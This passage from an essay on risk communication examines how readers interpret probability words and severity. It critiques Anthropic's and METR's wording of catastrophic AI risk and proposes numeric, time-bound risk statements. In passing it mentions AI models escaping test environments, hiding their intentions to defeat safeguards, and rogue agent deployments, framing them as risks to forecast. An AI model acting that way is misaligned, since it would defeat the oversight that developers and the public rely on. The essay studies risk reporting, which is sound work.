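New words are unlikely to help. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, asked 1,003 adults in England how many people in 10,000 would get a side effect described by each of 19 phrases. The answers fell into two groups, one for phrases like "common" and "likely" and another for phrases like "rare" and "unlikely", and varied little within each group. The European table has five rows, but these readers distinguished roughly two levels of risk. The low group included both "very unlikely" and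 "extremely unlikely", so few readers may notice the difference when a developer chooses the stronger phrase.

### Does any of this remove the severity effect?

Webster and colleagues' survey also shows why agreement with a table is a poor test of whether the table fixes the problem. For every phrase, people gave lower numbers when the side effect was severe (a seizure or difficulty breathing) than when it was mild (a headache or nausea). This is the reverse of a severity effect, and familiarity with headaches probably explains it. Because people overestimated nearly everything, the lower numbers for severe side effects were closer to the official ranges. The European terms therefore seemed to work better for severe outcomes, but not because of the table.

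Only a few experiments have varied both severity and format. Sawant and Sansgiry (2018), in *Communicating risk of medication side-effects*, asked 196 adults in public places to rate the risk to their health from four imaginary drugs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The side effect was either facial flushing or stomach bleeding, and the description used either words alone or words and a number. Ratings were higher for bleeding in every case, by these margins:

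| Frequency of the side effect | Words only | Words and a number |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| High | 39.7 points | 35.5 points |

Adding a number narrowed both gaps by around five points, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Even a reliable change wouldn't show whether numbers fix the problem, because participants were rating the risk to their health, and stomach bleeding is more dangerous than flushing at any given probability. The stated frequencies also differed, with bleeding at 2 in 100 and flushing at 10 in 100 in the low condition.

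Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2003), in *Communicating risk of medication side effects*, asked people for probabilities. In their second experiment, 180 people read about mild or severe side effects in words or numbers, and only seven gave an estimate inside the European range. Webster and colleagues report that people in that experiment gave the words higher estimates when the side effect was mild. But mild side effects are normally more frequent, so the design can't separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate. Mandel and Irwin's versions about civilians surviving or dying don't isolate severity either. If half of a group dies, the other half survives, so both versions describe the same outcome.

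No published experiment seems to have tested all three formats with the same event at two levels of harm and measured how probable readers think the event is. The evidence on the severity effect and the evidence on formats come from separate experiments, so any claim that brackets or numbers remove the effect is a guess.

Numbers may not completely remove the effect of severity. The poisonous apples raised people's estimates without any probability word, although participants had to judge the proportion by eye, which left some room for error. Printed numbers don't leave that room, but Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, found that context affected how people interpreted those too. Their participants read an expert's numeric forecast, such as a 30% chance of malaria in Calcutta or Honolulu, and then rated how certain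 the event seemed on a scale without numbers.

Windschitl and Weber attribute such differences to two kinds of thinking. When people think by rules, they treat 30% as the same probability in any setting. When they think by association, a 30% chance of malaria can feel larger in Calcutta than in Honolulu because malaria fits their image of Calcutta better, even if their beliefs about base rates don't explain the difference. Severity might have a similar effect, though the experiments varied how well an event fitted its setting, not how harmful it was. If it does, readers of a risk report could repeat a printed number correctly and still feel that it was larger for a catastrophe than for a minor fault. An experiment that only asked them for the number wouldn't detect this.

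Sirota and Juanchich argued that readers may also suspect a number was chosen out of tact, and readers still have to guess which event it describes. In the battery studies, people thought that "unlikely" best described a battery lasting four hours, longer than any in the sample. *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?* describes a similar experiment with a number added to the word. People still tended to choose values at or beyond the top of the range, even though something with a 20% chance should have happened fairly often. But the word and number together gave more accurate answers than the number alone, which favours keeping the word. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, note that the case for mixed formats came from comparing them with words alone. If readers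 of a risk report also assumed an extreme outcome, they would attach the printed probability to a worse disaster than the developer meant.

### What a narrower range can and can't do

Asymmetric loss gives the best reason to expect that numbers would help, because on that theory severity can raise an estimate only as far as the vagueness of the phrase allows. For the reader in the earlier example, who treats guessing too low as nine times as bad as guessing too high, the rise above the midpoint is 40% of the range's width:

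| Wording | Midpoint | Cautious estimate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely (10–40%)" | 25% | 37% | 12 points |
| "20–30%" | 25% | 29% | 4 points |
| "25%" | 25% | 25% | None |

The first row also shows how a format can succeed in the experiments without removing the severity effect. A reader who raises an estimate from 25% to 37% because the outcome is terrible stays within NATO's range, so Mandel and Irwin would have counted both estimates as correct. That 12-point rise is two or three times as large as the one severity seems to have produced in the island experiments. A researcher has to compare the estimates themselves to find out whether a bracket removes the effect.

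A narrower range can also prevent bad decisions. The mayor in the earlier example read "unlikely" as 0–33% and built a $20 million flood barrier that wasn't worth its price. If the report had given the chance as 15–18%, even the cautious estimate of the expected damage would have been $17.7 million, and the mayor would not have built the barrier.

How well a numeric table works depends on whether the reader believes the range. Suppose a company puts the chance of an accident at 20–30%. A reader thinks there is an 80% chance that this is right and a 20% chance that the company is understating the danger, in which case the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the reader's best estimate is about 26%. If guessing too low is nine times as bad as guessing too high, it is 55%. The severity of the outcome can still move the estimate by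 almost thirty points, even though the range is only ten points wide, because the reader doesn't fully trust the range. Replacing the range with exactly 25% would barely change the 55% estimate. Evidence that the company's earlier estimates had been accurate would lower it much more.

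## What could developers write about rare catastrophes instead?

Translation tables are little help to a developer writing about very rare events, because the lowest entry in each one either covers too wide a range or stops too high. The climate panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a writer would use it for both a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, the first means 900,000 expected deaths and the second means 100. NATO's lowest phrase covers everything below 10%. The American intelligence table stops at 1% and has no phrase for anything rarer.

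A developer could invent a new phrase for each further tenfold drop in probability, but the survey by Webster and colleagues suggests that few readers would notice the difference. Writing "about 1 in 10,000" avoids the problem, as long as the developer has an estimate.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because it believed Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do its researchers' jobs. Its automated tests no longer supported that belief well. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set, and it scored 0.613 on another, just above the 0.6 threshold Anthropic had chosen for an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest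 improvements to the tools around it.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 49% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR concluded that the answers to this question fit any probability from 0% to 50%.

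A probability below 50% can support a "very low" risk of catastrophe only if the later steps are very improbable. Suppose "very low" means less than one in 1,000. If the chance of the capability could be as high as 50%, the chance that the capability leads to catastrophe has to be below one in 500. But Anthropic considered catastrophic effects "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly all research in key fields. Automating nearly all research is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, which helps Anthropic's case, but the survey question didn't measure how much harder it is.

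Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR left the objection out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

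METR also criticized Anthropic for following up only with survey respondents whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results toward lower risk. It also objected that Anthropic introduced the questionnaire by saying it would help in "ruling out or in" a dangerous level of ability, and described the capabilities in the key table as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried that staff are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work, and that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of that research.

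METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff enter any percentage. Letting staff enter a percentage seems better for rare catastrophes, because a "<1%" option, like the climate panel's lowest phrase, doesn't distinguish a chance of 1 in 200 from 1 in a million. Either change might itself affect the answers, as the choice of scale did for Mazur and Merz's patients. A company could check for this by giving each half of its staff a different scale.

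METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low". It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. So Anthropic's rating may have been right even though its survey couldn't justify it. But neither organisation gave a number, so they may have agreed only on the phrase, as Sherman Kent's Board did.

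Anthropic reported its next survey more informatively. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and that four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the participants, but this time it didn't. Readers can see the disagreement and decide how much to discount it.

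### Words that depend on the harm

Some industries tie their probability words to the severity of the harm. Under European guidance for large aeroplanes, reproduced by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Less severe failures are allowed to be more likely.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The overall target is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the total:

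(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per hour

The unit of a probability matters as much as the number. Suppose a hypothetical type of aircraft has 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 75,000 hours before retirement, for a total of 75 million hours. A failure with a one in a billion chance per hour then has about a 7.5% chance of happening during the fleet's life. With 100 such failure conditions, the expected number of accidents is 7.5. Engineers could correctly call each of these failures "extremely improbable", but a reader who took that to mean the type would never crash would be badly wrong.

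Aviation also defines some risk terms in words that show whether they apply to one aeroplane or to all aeroplanes of a type. Sassofia (2024) lists several of these definitions. Engineers expect a "probable" failure at least once in the life of each aeroplane. A "remote" failure is unlikely to happen to any one aeroplane but may happen several times across all aeroplanes of the type. AI developers could likewise say whether "very low risk" refers to one person's conversations with a model or to everybody's. For example, a developer might write that it doesn't expect a particular kind of accident at any one customer, but that a few may happen across all its customers in a year.

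The US military combines severity and probability in a grid. NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduces the one from *MIL-STD-882E*, the Defense Department's standard for system safety. These are its first and last columns:

| Probability | Catastrophic harm | Negligible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | Medium |
| Probable | High | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Low |
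| Improbable | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard can't be rated "low" on this grid, however improbable, unless the designers eliminate it. A single death is enough to make a hazard catastrophic under the standard, so the rule would apply to the disasters in AI risk reports. A developer that used the grid couldn't rate the risk of those disasters "low" or "very low".

That might alarm people more than it informs them. On this grid, a trivial fault that happens all the time is also "medium", so someone who sees only that word can't distinguish it from a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. The standard's remedy is to report the severity and probability ratings together as a code, which is "4A" for the trivial fault and "1E" for the improbable disaster. Anthropic gives a single rating without such a code.

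The UK government's National Risk Register also uses a grid, but with numbers. It rates impact and likelihood separately from one to five, and each level of likelihood has a range of percentages. These cover a period of five years for accidents and natural disasters and two years for deliberate attacks. Each rating is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that the register describes, so readers don't have to guess how bad a disaster the government has in mind. For the rarest catastrophes, though, the register has much the same problem as the translation tables, because its lowest level covers everything below 0.2%.

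### Where aviation's numbers come from

Nobody could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour simply by flying. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure.

Engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. Suppose a catastrophe requires two components to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

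1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion per hour

which is comfortably within the limit. But suppose that one time in a hundred, whatever breaks the first component also breaks the second. The chance of both is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times over the limit. The result depends on an assumption about independence that a reader of the final number can't see. The American guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, accordingly has a section on justifying assumptions, data sources and methods. The European guidance also requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

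AI developers lack most of what this calculation needs. A model has no components with known failure rates, and developers replace their models every few months. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt to safeguards. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that hid its intentions well would defeat several safeguards at once. Nobody has a list like aviation's 100 failure conditions, and *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, argues that many of the possible harms have "neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined".

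Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that other dangerous industries learned much of what they know from accidents. Learning from accidents won't work for a disaster that is irreversible the first time it happens.

Even without failure data, a developer can say how much risk it would accept. The one-in-a-billion figure began as a target, and engineers then had to show that their designs met it. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, including whether the company stated its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on setting such a limit. Many of their thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that weren't defined in measurable terms. Stating a limit would at least let outsiders notice if a company later relaxed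 it.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Researchers have started to adapt the calculation for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this work as early-stage and outlines a method that its developers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. They choose a typical scenario, break it into steps and estimate how often each step would succeed without AI. They then use tests of a model's abilities to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the results.

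A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 20 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss without AI is

20 × 0.05 × $10 million = $10 million a year

If AI raises the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes

30 × 0.08 × $10 million = $24 million a year

so AI is responsible for $14 million of it. A critic can dispute the 8% without rejecting the rest, which isn't possible with a rating of "low". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is another contribution to this work, and draws on research about probabilistic risk analysis and expert judgement in other fields.

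The risk of cyberattacks is relatively easy to estimate, because criminals carried them out long before AI and victims have some idea of their losses. For a catastrophe without precedent, most of the inputs to an estimate have to come from experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that researchers have hardly studied how well expert estimates work for advanced AI.

The largest recent exercise of this kind is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. For each risk, 272 experts divided their probabilities among outcomes ranging from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years and under two scenarios. Detailed descriptions of the harm at each level helped them picture the same outcomes.

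This format improves on a single rating because a reader who sees a separate probability for each level of harm doesn't have to guess whether "catastrophe" means 50 deaths or 50 million. The levels are harder to compare across different kinds of harm. According to the study, nobody can easily say how many deaths are as bad as the systematic suppression of voters. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. These are reasonable tests of knowledge, but they don't show that participants can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

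*Dark Speculation* proposes to deal with unimagined harms by alternating between writing plausible stories of catastrophe and assigning losses and probabilities to them. This may well turn up dangers that a fixed list would miss, though probabilities for invented stories will be even harder to check.

Developers can make their risk statements more specific without giving a probability, by naming the event and the period they cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed one danger, "rogue deployment" of AI agents inside AI companies, for the period from 16 February to 16 March. Most developers' ratings don't specify both the event and the period.

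### The case against numbers

Developers have some good reasons to avoid numbers, most obviously the lack of a base rate. Without past catastrophes to count, any figure is somebody's judgement. But "very low" is also a judgement, and being vaguer doesn't make it better founded. Mowshowitz points out that the grades have no strict definitions, and that in August Anthropic retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether the company had changed its estimate or its threshold for "low".

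False precision is mainly a worry with exact figures, which journalists would repeat without the caveats. A range that covers several factors of ten largely avoids the problem, particularly if the developer says how confident it is in the range and why. A very wide range may look useless, but "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" excludes 1%, which many readers would consider a fair reading of "very low".

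Developers could also publish the disagreement among their experts instead of resolving it. In both February and August, Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research. Suppose five assessors put the chance of some catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.2%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. If the company published all five estimates, readers could use the median to see what a typical assessor thinks, and a regulator who trusts the five equally could multiply the mean by the size of the harm to get the expected harm.

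Publishing numbers may also carry legal risks. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer could sensibly advise against publishing a numeric limit that a court can compare with the facts. This is a better argument against publishing limits than against publishing estimates. One catastrophe doesn't prove that an estimate of one in 1,000 was wrong, and the law's ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A company with private estimates of 5% might be in more trouble for writing "very low" than for publishing those estimates. Even so, company lawyers aren't rewarded for candour, and this objection may matter most in practice.

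Outsiders can't easily check the numbers either. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, that rises to 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely under both estimates, so an observer learns very little from them about which estimate was right.

Forecasts of smaller events are much easier to check. A company could publish probabilities for things that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as a model escaping its test environment or a safeguard being switched off by accident. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could have forecast whether, by the summer, a model would hack a real website during a test. Suppose a company gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance of happening within six months. It should expect about one to happen, and the chance of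 four or more is only 1.6%. If four happen, readers should trust its estimates of rarer dangers less. Good forecasts of minor accidents would be better evidence that the company can judge catastrophes than a series of undefined ratings, though they wouldn't prove it.

### One sentence, rewritten

In February, Anthropic concluded its assessment of automated research by writing that the "risk of a catastrophe under this threat model is very low", and gave the model's limited capabilities as the reason. That conclusion is a good one to practise rewriting. The numbers and dates below are invented for illustration.

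First, developers could name the event. "This threat model" refers to several pages that cover an authoritarian state gaining a decisive lead, AI models with dangerous goals, and a general acceleration of AI progress. The sentence could instead say "research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 leads to a disaster".

Developers should state how large a harm they mean, such as "a disaster that kills more than a million people". A death threshold leaves out a lasting shift in the balance of power, which was Anthropic's greatest concern and might not kill anyone. Developers should give the probability of that outcome in a separate sentence.

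The period has two parts because the research could take place this year and the harm could follow later. "Research automated in the next 12 months" and "a disaster by the end of 2031" would cover both parts.

The company could ask 20 assessors to estimate the probability, then report the median and the range that contains most of their estimates. It should also explain what the estimates are based on, which here would be tests of the model and experience of using it, since there are no past cases.

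Finally, the company should say what would change its mind. In February, Anthropic wrote only that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident about the model's limits. The two conditions in the capability threshold that Anthropic used in September, about replacing its research staff and doubling the pace of progress, are specific enough to serve here. Put together, the new version reads:

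> We asked 20 assessors how likely it is that research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 in the next 12 months will lead to a disaster that kills more than a million people by the end of 2031. Their median answer was 1 in 10,000, and 16 answered between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. They based this on tests of the model and our experience using it, because there are no past cases. We would raise the estimate if our models could replace our research staff, or if AI doubled the pace of our research.

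This version is about five times as long as the original, and many people will read only the summary table. The table could still include "about 1 in 10,000 by the end of 2031, for a disaster with over a million deaths".

The experiments support some of these changes better than others:

| Change | Evidence that it helps readers |
|---|---|
| Put the range in the sentence | Good, though mostly for probabilities of 5% and above |
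| Leave out "very low" | Mixed, but better where the word suggests a much higher number |
| Name the event and the size of the harm | Indirect, from people who assumed an extreme outcome |
| Give the period | None from these experiments |
| Give the basis and what would change the estimate | None from these experiments |

The last two rows are still useful because a reviewer can't check an estimate without a date or basis. The new version also replaces "unlikely" with "how likely", which may make it less reassuring. That is an improvement only if readers were too relaxed to begin with.

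If asymmetric loss explains the severity effect, the rewriting should also weaken that effect. In the earlier example, the cautious reader had only the words "very low" and raised the estimate 40-fold, from one in 10,000 to one in 250. If the same reader accepts a range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the cautious estimate is about one in 1,600, only about six times the middle value. A reader who thinks the company chose its assessors for their optimism will make a higher estimate.
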